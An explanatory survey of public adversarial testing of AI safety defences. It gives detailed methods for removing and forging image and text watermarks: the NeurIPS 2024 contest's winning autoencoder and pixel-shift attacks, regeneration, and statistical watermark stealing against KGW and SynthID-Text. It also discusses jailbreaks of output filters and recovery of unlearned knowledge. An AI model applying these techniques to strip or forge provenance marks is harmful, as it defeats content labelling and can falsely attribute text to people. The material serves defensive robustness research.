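# Public adversarial testing of AI safety defences: watermarks, unlearning and output filters

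## What is tested, by whom, and with what access

AI companies and researchers publish defences, which are methods meant to prevent or reveal misuse of AI systems. Some defences put a hidden mark in generated text or images, others remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and others block harmful answers before a user sees them. In public adversarial testing, people who did not design a defence try to defeat it and publish the results. The practice comes from cryptography, where specialists trust a cipher only after others have spent years failing to break it.

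### Three kinds of defence

A watermark is a hidden signal in generated text or images that the holder of a secret key can detect. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, describe the most widely studied scheme for text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the key splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model becomes slightly more likely to pick a green token. A reader notices nothing. The detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. If a text of T tokens contains g green ones, and human writing contains them in a share p₀, the detector computes

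z = (g − p₀T) / √(T p₀(1 − p₀))

and flags the text when z passes a threshold. For a text of 200 tokens with p₀ = 0.5, chance predicts 100 green tokens. A text with 130 has a z of about 4.2, and human writing would get that far roughly once in a hundred thousand texts.

Watermarks mostly serve people who had no part in generating the content. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in the survey *SoK*, list readers facing misinformation, teachers marking essays, and developers who want to keep generated text out of their training data. The European Union's AI Act also obliges providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way. An attacker can defeat a watermark by removal, which strips the mark from generated content, or by forgery, which makes other content pass as marked. Many papers call these "scrubbing" and "spoofing". *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence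 Units* (2026) counts removal as a success only if the content survives, since an attacker could otherwise beat the detector by discarding the text. Carmona and colleagues think forgery does more harm than removal, since a forged mark can falsely attribute words to a company or an individual.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge or abilities, such as knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. A developer who relies on it assures the public that the knowledge is gone, which is a bigger promise than that the model will refuse to share it. A model that refuses a question may still hold the answer in its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, and somebody may find a wording or a little extra training that brings the answer out. The assurance matters most when the developer releases the weights, because nobody can supervise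 the model afterwards. An outsider breaks the defence by recovering the knowledge from the altered model. Teaching the model the same facts afresh should not count, although recovering and reteaching are hard to tell apart in practice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) places unlearning among the fields where later work regularly breaks published defences, and cites six papers from 2024.

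An output filter is a separate classifier that checks a model's answers, and often its inputs, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The model behind the filter may still be able to produce the harmful answer. The service provider promises to protect everyone a harmful answer could hurt, but it can keep that promise only while it runs the model itself, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. A single harmful answer that gets through is a break in the narrow sense. A universal jailbreak, one attack strategy that gets a guarded model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions, is more serious because a person planning real harm is likely to need many answers. Filters can also block harmless requests, and a test that ignored these false alarms would give a perfect score to a filter that blocks everything.

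### Static and adaptive attacks

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, but their test is often weaker than it looks. Many use a static attack set, which is a fixed list of known attacks reused without change. Nasr and colleagues find this habit throughout recent work on language models, where researchers take stored prompts that fooled an earlier model or run a generic automated attack with little compute. Those attacks were designed to beat a different system, so a new defence can block all of them and still be open to a slightly different attack, which a real attacker will look for after being blocked.

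An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against the particular defence under test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker must build it after the defence is complete. If the defenders patch the defence after a break, the attacker has to start again on the patched version. A defence that withstands non-adaptive attacks can fail against adaptive ones. When Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published language-model defences adaptively, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority.

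The same thing had happened years earlier with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and many have proposed defences. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting such images. One was a network trained to recognise altered pictures of handwritten digits. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier without trying to evade the detector, the detector caught 98.5% of their images. They then attacked both together, and every attempt succeeded with alterations only about 10% larger on average. Attacks tailored in this way defeated all ten methods, though two methods made the attacker's work harder on simple datasets.

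Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, except two that offered mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine had the same flaw. An attacker with full access normally computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. The seven defences disrupted this computation, but images that could fool the classifier still existed. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaced each pixel's brightness with a series of on-off values, which have no usable gradient. The attack in the paper that proposed it left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the on-off values, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0% under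 the same limit on alterations. In total, they broke six defences completely and one partially.

The claims made for the two remaining defences held up under strong testing. Both defences used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attack images. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack, so neither stopped the attacks.

Researchers responded to these results with more adaptive testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defence papers with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests by their own authors, and circumvented all thirteen. Authors had commonly borrowed an attack adapted to an earlier defence without reworking it for their own. Passing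 a test described as adaptive is therefore little guarantee that a defence will hold. The result can't be read as a failure rate for the whole field, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas. They also do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless.

Earlier work concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly automated them with a tool that assembles attacks from components of earlier ones. On 24 defences it matched or beat the best standard attack suite, and for ten models it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. The components still came from people who had broken defences by hand. Defences have changed little. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still works but scales poorly to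 large models and protects only against the kind of alteration used in training. Defences with mathematical guarantees typically cover only alterations too small to see.

### Competitions, bounties and re-evaluation papers

In a competition, the organisers publish a task, a scoring rule and a deadline, and rank whoever enters. The format is useful because it attracts many people, with over 500 taking part in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues. However, entrants work for the score, so they may not explore flaws that earn no points.

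In a bounty, the provider offers to pay for attacks on its own system that meet a written criterion. This lets outsiders test a live product whose weights stay secret. The provider also chooses the target, the access, the criterion and the price, so an unclaimed prize is hard to interpret. The defence may be strong, or skilled attackers may have had better-paid work.

In a re-evaluation paper, a few researchers choose published defences and test them one at a time. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper for reasons why the defence might fail, studied the source code, built the simplest attack that would test their guess, and revised it when it stalled. They also wrote to the designers of all thirteen defences, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. This is the most thorough of the three formats for a defence whose code is available. However, it depends on a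 handful of people, and a failed attack is probably harder to publish than a successful one.

An outsider in any of these settings has to stay within the threat model, which is the defence's stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that claims to resist alterations up to a certain size, measured in a certain way. An attack that uses a different measure may reveal something useful about the defence's limits, but it does not refute the claim.

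### What the attacker knows and sees

A threat model normally assumes that the attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the key. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of security design from 1883. The assumption is close to true for text watermarks. According to Carmona and colleagues, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all now watermark generated text and have explained how their schemes work. An attacker who knows the design can also choose the attack that suits it. If the key produces new word lists every few tokens, the attacker rewrites the text, because small edits scramble the signal. If the lists stay fixed, the attacker can learn them from samples and forge the mark. A watermark may therefore look secure in a paper that tested only the less effective attack.

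An attacker may have the algorithm, the secret key or the model weights without having the others. Shen, Huang and Wan (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, assume an attacker who knows the watermarking scheme completely and can query the model, but has no key. Carlini and colleagues accept such a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A provider can replace a watermark key by drawing a new one, but whether an attacker can extract the key depends on the scheme. Output filters fit these conditions less well because they have no key. The provider withholds the filter's weights instead, but replacing them takes new training, and users can learn something from each verdict about what the filter blocks. If a developer has openly released an unlearned model, the attacker has the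 weights and there is no secret left to protect.

Attacks are also usually classified by what the attacker can see during the attack, from no-box to white-box. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how this access affects attacks on text watermarks. The researchers generated answers to 1,000 open-ended questions and set the detector to wrongly flag one in 1,000 unmarked texts. For forgery, they started from human-written answers. The table gives the attacker's success against a single-key watermark.

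| Access | What the detector returns | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by editing 10% of words | Forgery by editing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-box | Nothing | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Black-box | A yes or no | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Grey-box | A p-value for the whole text | Close to white-box | Close to white-box | Close to white-box |
| White-box | A score for each token | 99.9% | 72.2% | 56.3% |

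The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high by chance. Grey-box access is close to white-box access because the attacker can remove one token, see how much the p-value changes, and estimate that token's score from the change. An attacker who wants to keep most of the wording, or to forge a watermark, depends almost entirely on these detailed scores, while one who is willing to reword everything hardly needs the detector.

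The same terms apply to other defences. A user of a filtered chat service who sees only an answer or a block has black-box access, and would have grey-box access if the service also showed the filter's score. Someone who downloads an unlearned model has white-box access.

Authors do not use these terms consistently, as Athalye and colleagues complained in 2018. In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a no-box attacker knows nothing about the system. Milis and colleagues use the term to mean only that the attacker gets no feedback from the detector. Two papers that report "no-box" results may therefore have tested quite different attackers, because an attacker without feedback can still know a lot about the system. *PURA* (2026), which proposes a new text watermark, describes an adaptive attacker who never sees the detector's verdict but has the full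 specification, collections of watermarked text, and a home-made copy of the watermarking system to practise on.

### The attack success rate

Most tests summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack meets the test's stated criterion. Work on image classifiers often reports the classifier's accuracy under attack instead, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

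Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the term "judge" for whatever decides whether each trial met the criterion, which may be a person, a simple text match or another language model. In their hypothetical example, one attack scores 65% and another scores 40%. The higher score does not necessarily mean a better attack, because the two rates may not estimate the same quantity. To do so, they must be based on the same forbidden questions, conditions and definition of success. The number of tries per question and the judge's mistakes can also shift the rates. They liken a careless reading of the scores to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

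A low attack success rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because an attacker needs only one way through and no finite list of failed attempts can show that none exists. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, yet an attacker who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly. The success rate in any test is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve under the same rules. One of the ICLR defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. The strongest attack in the original paper left 32.8% accuracy, and a more thorough attack was dismissed there as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack over the full range of random changes and reduced accuracy to zero.

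A low success rate sometimes comes from a faulty attack. An attacker who may alter an image without limit should succeed 100% of the time, so a lower rate suggests a problem with the attack. Athalye and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign when black-box attacks beat white-box ones, since a white-box attacker has all the access a black-box attacker has and more.

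## The NeurIPS competition to remove image watermarks

"Erasing the Invisible" was a public contest, part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024, in which teams tried to remove hidden watermarks from AI-generated images without spoiling the images. Researchers at the University of Maryland led the organising team. TRAILS, an AI institute at the university, reports in *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks* that the university's computing institute and the watermarking start-up Trufo jointly offered $7,000 in prizes. The contest's website, Erasing the Invisible (2024), lists a practice phase starting on 31 July and a submission phase from 16 September to 7 November. The organisers announced the winners on 15 December. They used different images and watermarks for practice and for the contest itself, so nobody could perfect an attack in advance.

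The contest was much smaller than first announced. According to NeurIPS's *Erasing the Invisible* page, entrants were to develop their attacks on 10,000 images and the organisers were to judge the final versions on 50,000. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) report in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* that entrants worked on 300 images per track. Their team, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, won both tracks. With only 300 images, a team can inspect every one by hand, and it can tune its attack on the same images that the leaderboard scores. A large separate set would have better tested whether an attack works on new images.

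### Two tracks

In the black-box track, entrants received only the watermarked images. In the beige-box track, each image also came with a label naming its watermarking method. Shamshad and colleagues could therefore read about how the method worked, but they did not know its settings or which model had generated the images. The prize money was $5,100 for the black-box track and $1,900 for the beige-box track.

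Unlike in most papers, "black-box" here meant only that entrants did not know the watermarking method. Entrants in both tracks also got scores from a leaderboard, which an attacker outside the contest would not have if the provider kept its detector private.

TRAILS counts eight watermarking pipelines in the contest, from older basic methods to recent ones. The black-box track had more variety, including some complex combinations. The beige-box track used a modified version of StegaStamp and a variant of Tree-Ring, with 150 images for each.

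### How the two named watermarks work

StegaStamp adds its watermark to a finished image. One neural network, the encoder, takes the image and a string of bits and returns a nearly identical image that contains the string. A second network, the decoder, reads the string back. The designers trained the two networks together and, between encoding and decoding, simulated the damage caused by printing an image and photographing the print, such as blur, noise, altered colours and a tilted perspective. This trained the encoder to hide the bits in a way that survives such damage. Error-correcting codes help recover the string when the decoder misreads part of it.

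A detector then compares the decoded bits with the known message. With a 100-bit message, an intact watermark gives almost no wrong bits. If the decoder's output for an unmarked image resembles coin flips, about 50 bits will be wrong.

Tree-Ring adds its watermark earlier, while the image is being made. A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. *Erasing the Invisible*, a project report by Sawant, Bartakke and colleagues from the University of California, San Diego, describes how Tree-Ring alters the starting noise. It applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the noise as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its peaks). It writes a ring-shaped key into these values and converts them back into noise, from which the model generates the picture as usual. To check a picture, the detector runs the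 generation backwards to estimate the starting noise, applies the Fourier transform again and measures the distance from the key. A small distance means the picture carries the watermark. *MarkDiffusion* (2025), an open-source toolkit for this family of watermarks, has a separate module for the backward step.

Researchers call such marks semantic watermarks, because the altered noise influences the structure of the picture and there is no separate layer for an attacker to clean off. The detector does depend on the position of everything in the picture, however. If someone shifts a picture sideways by d pixels out of a width of N, a wave that repeats k times across the picture keeps its strength, but its phase changes by

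360° × k × d / N.

If a wave repeats ten times across the image, shifting the image by 1% of its width changes the wave's phase by 36 degrees. A person would hardly notice the shift, but the recovered values no longer match the key.

### The score

The organisers scored each entry for detection and image quality. For detection, they ran the decoder on 10,000 unmarked images and set the threshold so that only 0.1% of them would count as marked. The detection score, D, was the share of attacked images that still counted as marked at that threshold, so an entry that removed every watermark would score 0.

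The quality score, Q, combined eight measures of how much the attack had degraded the images. Some compared pixels or local structure directly. Others used neural networks to estimate how similar two pictures looked, how realistic a set of pictures was, or whether a picture had become uglier or gained visible flaws. The organisers put all eight on a common scale and weighted them so that a lower Q meant less damage.

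The totals of the top three entries in each track all fit the formula

total = √(D² + Q²),

which is the distance from a perfect entry with no detection and no damage. The organisers' demonstration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, plots the two scores against each other with circles around the zero point, which fits the same reading. An entrant who submitted the images untouched would have Q at 0 and D near 1, and so a total near 1. An entrant who replaced them with unrelated pictures would do about as badly for the opposite reason.

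Squaring the scores gives the larger one more influence. Once a team had removed nearly all the watermarks, it could improve its total more by repairing the images than by removing the rest. The winners' first version for the beige-box track had a D of 0.023 and a Q of 0.192. Their final version let more watermarks survive, with a D of 0.037, but Q fell to 0.153 and the total improved from 0.193 to 0.157. The team could therefore remove more watermarks than its winning entry did.

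Teams could submit to the leaderboard up to five times a day in each track, which allowed more than 250 scored attempts over the submission phase. The average team made about nine. Each score covered 300 images and revealed little about any single one, but a team could change how it treated one group of images and see whether the total improved. Shamshad and colleagues used leaderboard results this way to compare diffusion models.

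The teams leading the leaderboard had to give the organisers their methods and code for checking, and the rules banned exploiting loopholes such as a leaked watermarking model. Human judges then chose the winners, because a team may improve a quality metric without improving the picture.

### Results

The contest drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. The organisers, Ding, An and colleagues (2025), write in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* that the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping visual quality high. The table lists the top three teams in each track, taken from the final leaderboard that the winners published. Its image counts are calculated from the detection scores.

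| Track | Team | Images still detected, of 300 | D | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | MBZUAI | 13 | 0.043 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Black-box | Sharif | 19 | 0.063 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| Black-box | UFL | 26 | 0.087 | 0.177 | 0.197 |
| Beige-box | MBZUAI | 11 | 0.037 | 0.153 | 0.157 |
| Beige-box | Sony | 15 | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| Beige-box | Sharif | 38 | 0.127 | 0.222 | 0.256 |

TRAILS lists Sony as third in the black-box track, but the table lists UFL. The human judging might explain the difference, but neither account gives a reason.

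The winners' headline figure of 95.7% removal comes from the black-box track. They also report beating the runners-up on detection by 31.7% in that track and 26% in the beige-box track. These percentages make the lead look larger than it was, which was six images in the black-box track and four in the beige-box track. The contest is much better evidence that several teams could remove these watermarks than of whose method was best.

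A top-five average is the more useful number for judging a defence, because others can copy a good attack once somebody has published it, though it would describe a typical attacker poorly. The result is also worse for the watermarks because the prizes were small. No team could earn more than $4,400, even by winning both tracks.

### The winning entry

To attack the StegaStamp images, Shamshad and colleagues used a trained StegaStamp encoder that anyone can download. They generated 1,000 pictures and marked each one twice, once with a random message and once with the same message with every bit reversed. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to turn the first version of each picture into the second. The two versions differ mainly in the watermark, so the network learned to change the watermark and leave the rest of the picture alone. Training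 took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The attack also worked on the contest's modified StegaStamp, even though the team did not know its settings.

The rebuilt images had lost some colour and contrast. The team repaired them by adjusting the output for each image separately and then copying colour and contrast from the marked original. The repair changed the quality figures for the StegaStamp images considerably:

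| Measure | What it compares | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | Pixel values, in decibels | 21.9 | 28.1 |
| SSIM (higher is better, at most 1) | Local structure | 0.647 | 0.823 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | Similarity as judged by a neural network | 0.264 | 0.078 |
| FID (lower is better) | Statistics of the whole set of images | 85.4 | 30.8 |

The attack on the Tree-Ring images needed no training. The team shifted each image a few pixels sideways, which upset the phases as described above, and then restored the strip at the edge from the original. PSNR was only about 14, far below the StegaStamp figure, because almost every pixel had moved. Yet the images looked nearly unchanged, and their FID was 12.5, better than that of the repaired StegaStamp images. The pixel-based part of the quality score thus overstated the visible damage, and human judges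 can correct for this sort of error.

### When the method was unknown

In the black-box track, the team first looked for traces of the watermarks. They examined all 300 images and their Fourier spectra by eye and sorted the images into four groups. Forty-nine had odd patterns along the borders, 49 had circular patterns in the spectrum, 100 had square patterns in the spectrum, and 102 showed nothing unusual. About two thirds of the images therefore contained clues to how they had been marked, although the organisers had disclosed nothing about this.

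The team reused the approach it had developed for StegaStamp on the images with border or circular patterns. It combined a light regeneration with a sideways shift for those with square patterns. Regeneration means adding noise to an image and having a diffusion model remove it, which produces a natural-looking image with similar content but without much of the hidden signal. The team used a stronger regeneration on the 102 images without visible traces, guided by a caption ChatGPT had written for each image to help preserve its content.

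That last group lost the most visual quality, including some fine detail. The team could still remove a watermark that left no visible traces, but had to use a blunter attack. The paper's abstract calls the effect on quality negligible, which understates the loss for a third of the black-box images.

Several other attempts failed. Regenerating a picture four times removed most of the watermarks but washed out the textures. Rebuilding pictures from their outlines and a caption produced convincing images but left the watermark largely intact. Adding perturbations designed with white-box methods damaged the images without removing the watermarks.

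Entrants in the beige-box track knew the watermarking method, and the winners removed slightly more watermarks there than in the black-box track, 96.3% against 95.7%. However, the first, second and third-placed entries in the black-box track each had a better total score than their beige-box counterparts. This doesn't show that knowing the method is useless, because the tracks differed in other ways. They contained different watermarks, and the black-box track offered more money. Half of the beige-box images used Tree-Ring, which can be removed by shifting the image, but shifting worsens the score on pixel measures. To measure how much knowing the method helps, the organisers would have needed to give both kinds of entrant the same images.

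### An independent re-implementation

The winners had not released their code, so Sawant and colleagues rebuilt the entry from the paper. They had no access to the official scoring server and used public detectors on images they had generated and watermarked themselves. For StegaStamp, their image quality was slightly below the winners', with a PSNR of 26.4 against 28.1 and an SSIM of 0.777 against 0.823. They write in their abstract that their quality matches or slightly exceeds the winners', but this is true only for some measures on some of the black-box groups.

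Sawant and colleagues also counted the bits that the decoder misread, which the contest score does not show. Before the attack, it misread an average of 0.08 of the 100 bits. After the autoencoder, it misread 76.6 on the training images and 63.8 on the test images. Random guessing would give about 50 wrong bits, and rarely more than 60, so the autoencoder had partly reversed the message. A detector that also looked for the reversed message could probably have caught some of these images. After the repair of colour and contrast, the average on the test images fell to 46.8. Sawant and colleagues interpret the fall as a partial recovery of the hidden signal, but an unmarked image should give about the same number. If unmarked images give random bits, a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them would need 34 wrong bits or fewer to flag an image. On average, then, the message was gone,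 though the average does not show how many individual images remained detectable.

The Tree-Ring attack was harder to reproduce. Small shifts reduced detection only slightly, and the best result required a shift twice as large as the winners'. Even then, the detector flagged about 16% of the images. In the contest, at most 11 of the 150 Tree-Ring images (about 7%) stayed detectable. The contest used its own variant of Tree-Ring, so both results may be correct, but the success of a very small shift seems to depend on details of the watermark.

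### Other watermarks and later tests

The results apply only to the eight pipelines as the organisers configured them. TRAILS reports that most of the eight were not robust enough against the top teams, so one may have done better. But the winners of the black-box track failed to clean only 13 images. Even if all 13 had belonged to one of the groups of 49, the winners would have cleaned nearly three quarters of that group. Watermarks outside the contest, such as Google's proprietary SynthID for images, would need their own tests.

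The contest also tested only removal, not how easily someone could forge these watermarks. The detectors stayed fixed, whereas a provider could respond to an attack. For instance, a detector could counter a simple shift by undoing a range of possible shifts and testing each version. This would take more computing, and each extra test would add a chance of flagging an unmarked image by mistake.

Regeneration is the attack most likely to work on other watermarks, since the attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2025) cites earlier experiments by Xuandong Zhao, one of the contest's organisers, and colleagues, in which regeneration cut detection of several leading watermarks from nearly 100% to roughly chance. The paper adds that strong diffusion editing can also defeat VINE, a newer watermark that uses a generative model to become more robust.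 It also warns that ordinary users who edit a picture with a diffusion tool may erase the watermark without meaning to. For a provider, this may be a bigger problem than deliberate removal, because many images edited for innocent reasons would lose their label.

*MarkCleaner* (2026) distinguishes regeneration methods that reconstruct the given image as faithfully as possible from those that generate its content anew. Faithful reconstruction works well against watermarks in the pixels but fails against semantic watermarks, which are part of the picture's structure, so a more accurate copy preserves more of the mark. Generating the content anew disrupts that structure and removes the mark. This is consistent with the winners' failed attempt to rebuild pictures from their outlines.

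Three members of the winning team, Shamshad, Lukas and Nandakumar, have since developed a different attack, which removes watermarks by generating the scene as it would look from a new viewpoint. Their paper, *RAVEN* (2026), compares this method with earlier ones using curves that plot image quality against detectability. These curves show how much quality is lost with each further reduction in detectability, whereas the contest's formula combined the two measures into one number per entry.

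Developers of new watermarks still often rely on milder tests. *MarkDiffusion* tests image robustness with rotation, cropping and scaling, noise, blur, JPEG compression and colour changes. These are sensible checks for accidental damage, but the set of attacks is fixed.

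## Text watermarks attacked by querying the model

The teams in the image contest had a fixed set of marked images, but someone attacking a text watermark can usually get as much marked text as they can pay for, because the model that adds the watermark answers any user's prompts. In the attacks below, the attacker queries only this model and doesn't know the secret key or see the detector's verdicts. Access to those verdicts would make further attacks possible. The researchers ran the watermarked models themselves and did not attack any commercial service.

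### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the green-list watermark, known as KGW after its first authors, in 2023. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The watermarking software feeds a secret key and the preceding h tokens (the "window") into a hash function, which returns a random-looking but repeatable number. The software uses this number to select a share γ of the vocabulary as the green list, then adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of each token on the list.

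A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so a δ of 2 multiplies the weight of every green token by e², or about 7.4. If γ is 0.25 and the green tokens would otherwise have had 25% of the probability, their share rises to

(0.25 × 7.4) / (0.25 × 7.4 + 0.75) ≈ 71%.

Real text contains fewer green tokens than this because the next word is often nearly certain. After "the United States of", for example, the boost changes almost nothing. Text that allows little choice of wording, such as computer code, therefore carries a weak watermark.

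The detector computes the z-score introduced earlier, with γ as the share of green tokens expected by chance. For a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, the expected count is 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.12. If the text contains 90, z is (90 − 50) / 6.12 ≈ 6.5 and the detector flags it at a threshold of 4. If a rewrite leaves only 60 green tokens, z falls to about 1.6 and the text passes as unmarked. Any count below 75 gives a z under 4, so a lighter rewrite could also evade detection.

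Replacing a word also affects detection of the next h tokens, because the word was part of their windows. The detector may rebuild the wrong lists for those tokens, which then count as green only by chance. A wide window therefore makes removal easier. Shen and colleagues measured this by having ChatGPT rewrite watermarked news text. They used a variant of KGW in which only the window token with the lowest hash value determines the lists. With a window of four tokens, a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts caught 73.5% of the rewritten ones. It caught 49.5% with a window of eight and 32.4% with a window of 32. Unigram, a watermark that uses the same lists throughout, did best at 91.8%.

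### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, changes how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. Ordinary software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text uses tournament sampling, which draws many candidates in the same way and compares them in pairs. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking value of 0 or 1, called a g-value, for each candidate. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and a coin flip settles ties. The winners go on to the next round, where they get new g-values, and the software outputs the last one left.

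Suppose the text so far is "My favourite fruit is the" and the software draws four candidates: mango, apple, mango and pear. In the first round, mango and pear have a g-value of 1 and apple has a 0, so mango beats apple in the first pair. The second pair, mango and pear, is a tie, and a coin toss picks pear. In the second round, mango has a 0 and pear has a 1, so the software writes "pear". Tokens chosen this way have more 1s among their g-values than expected by chance.

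A tournament of 30 rounds would need 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion for each token. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, tested a 30-round version that calculates the outcome instead. Let a token have probability p and g-value g in some round, and let q be the total probability of all tokens whose g-value is 1. After the round, the token's probability is

p × (1 + g − q).

The formula follows from the rules. A token with a g-value of 1 beats any token with a 0 and wins half its ties, while a token with a 0 can win only against another 0. If q is 0.5, the first round raises the share of tokens with a 1 from 50% to 75%. Different keys favour different tokens, and the gains and losses cancel when averaged over all keys, so the watermark does not systematically favour any word. Later rounds have less effect because the earlier ones have already concentrated the probability on a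 few tokens.

The detector rebuilds the g-values and averages them over all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text should score about 0.5. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) measured an average of 0.501 for unmarked texts and 0.563 for watermarked ones. A text of 200 tokens has 6,000 g-values in a 30-round tournament, so the average varies little by chance. The standard deviation among the unmarked texts was 0.009, so a typical watermarked text scored about seven standard deviations above the unmarked average.

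Rewriting weakens this watermark for the same reason it weakens a green list. In the version Li and colleagues tested, each g-value depends on the candidate token and the four tokens before it, so changing one word can change the g-values at five positions, its own and the next four.

### How an outsider learns the hidden preferences

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that an outsider without the key can estimate which tokens a watermark favours. The attacker collects answers from the watermarked model and ordinary text, then counts how often each token follows each context in the two collections. If a token follows a context much more often in the watermarked answers, the watermark probably favours it there.

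Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, reuse the scoring rule from that attack. Let r be a token's frequency after a given context in watermarked text, divided by its frequency after the same context in ordinary text. The token's score is

s = min(r, c) / c if r is at least 1, and 0 otherwise,

where c is a cap that limits the influence of extreme ratios. If a token follows "the" in 3% of cases in watermarked text and 1% in ordinary text, r is 3. With a cap of 5, the score is 0.6.

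The attacker then runs their own language model and adds a multiple of these scores to its logits. A positive multiple makes the model more likely to choose the tokens whose probability the watermark raises, which produces forgeries. Using a negative multiple in a paraphrasing model makes those tokens less likely, which helps remove the watermark. The attacker never learns the key and would have to collect data again if the provider replaced it.

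Shen and colleagues put the cost of forging a KGW variant with the original attack at under $50. Li and colleagues used 30,000 outputs when they repeated that attack, and Zhang and colleagues used 10,000. In forgery tests on KGW, Zhang and colleagues' own version of the attack needed only 2,000 outputs to match what the original achieved with 10,000.

A wide window protects against this kind of counting. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 possible one-token contexts but 2.5 billion two-token contexts, more than an attacker could practically collect. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by building several score tables, each of which ignores some positions in the context. Three positions give 2³ = 8 tables, and at each step the attack picks the table that seems to fit best. When they used only the table that matched the victim's design, a forged text outscored an unmarked one in over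 99% of random pairs. An attacker who doesn't know the design has to rely on the automatic choice, which gave 86% to 91% for windows of one to three tokens. Against a window of four, wider than the tables covered, the rate fell to 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Designers therefore seem to have to choose between resisting removal and resisting forgery. Shen and colleagues try to avoid this choice by using a wide window in which several tokens lead the detector to the same list, so an attacker has to change all of them. In their tests with a window of 32, this raised detection after a ChatGPT rewrite from 32.4% to 53.4% without making forgery easier. It also made the word lists less varied, which lowered the quality of the text, so their final design, SEEK, splits the vocabulary into parts with separate lists. The favourable results for SEEK come from its designers.

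### Removal when quality counts

Li and colleagues compared attacks by how often they removed the watermark and how often the resulting text was still usable. They tested six watermarks. KGW, Unigram and SIR change the logits, UW and DIP change the probabilities, and SynthID changes the sampling. The researchers applied each watermark to three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, using 100 prompts from each of three collections: web text to continue, general instructions and book reports. They examined 26,096 attacked texts. They aimed to set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts.

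Their removal rate is the share of initially detected texts that the detector no longer flags after the attack. The stricter measure also requires a grade of at least 3 out of 5 from Prometheus, a language model trained to grade text. It is a share of all texts, including those the detector missed before the attack. The table gives averages for the web-text prompts, calculated from the published result for each combination of watermark and model. Three combinations are missing for token editing.

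| Attack | How it works | Watermark removed | Removed with adequate quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted rewriting (SIRA) | Rewrites the passages that a helper model picks out as suspicious | 90% | 51% |
| Full rewriting (LLMP) | Has a language model rewrite the whole text | 87% | 69% |
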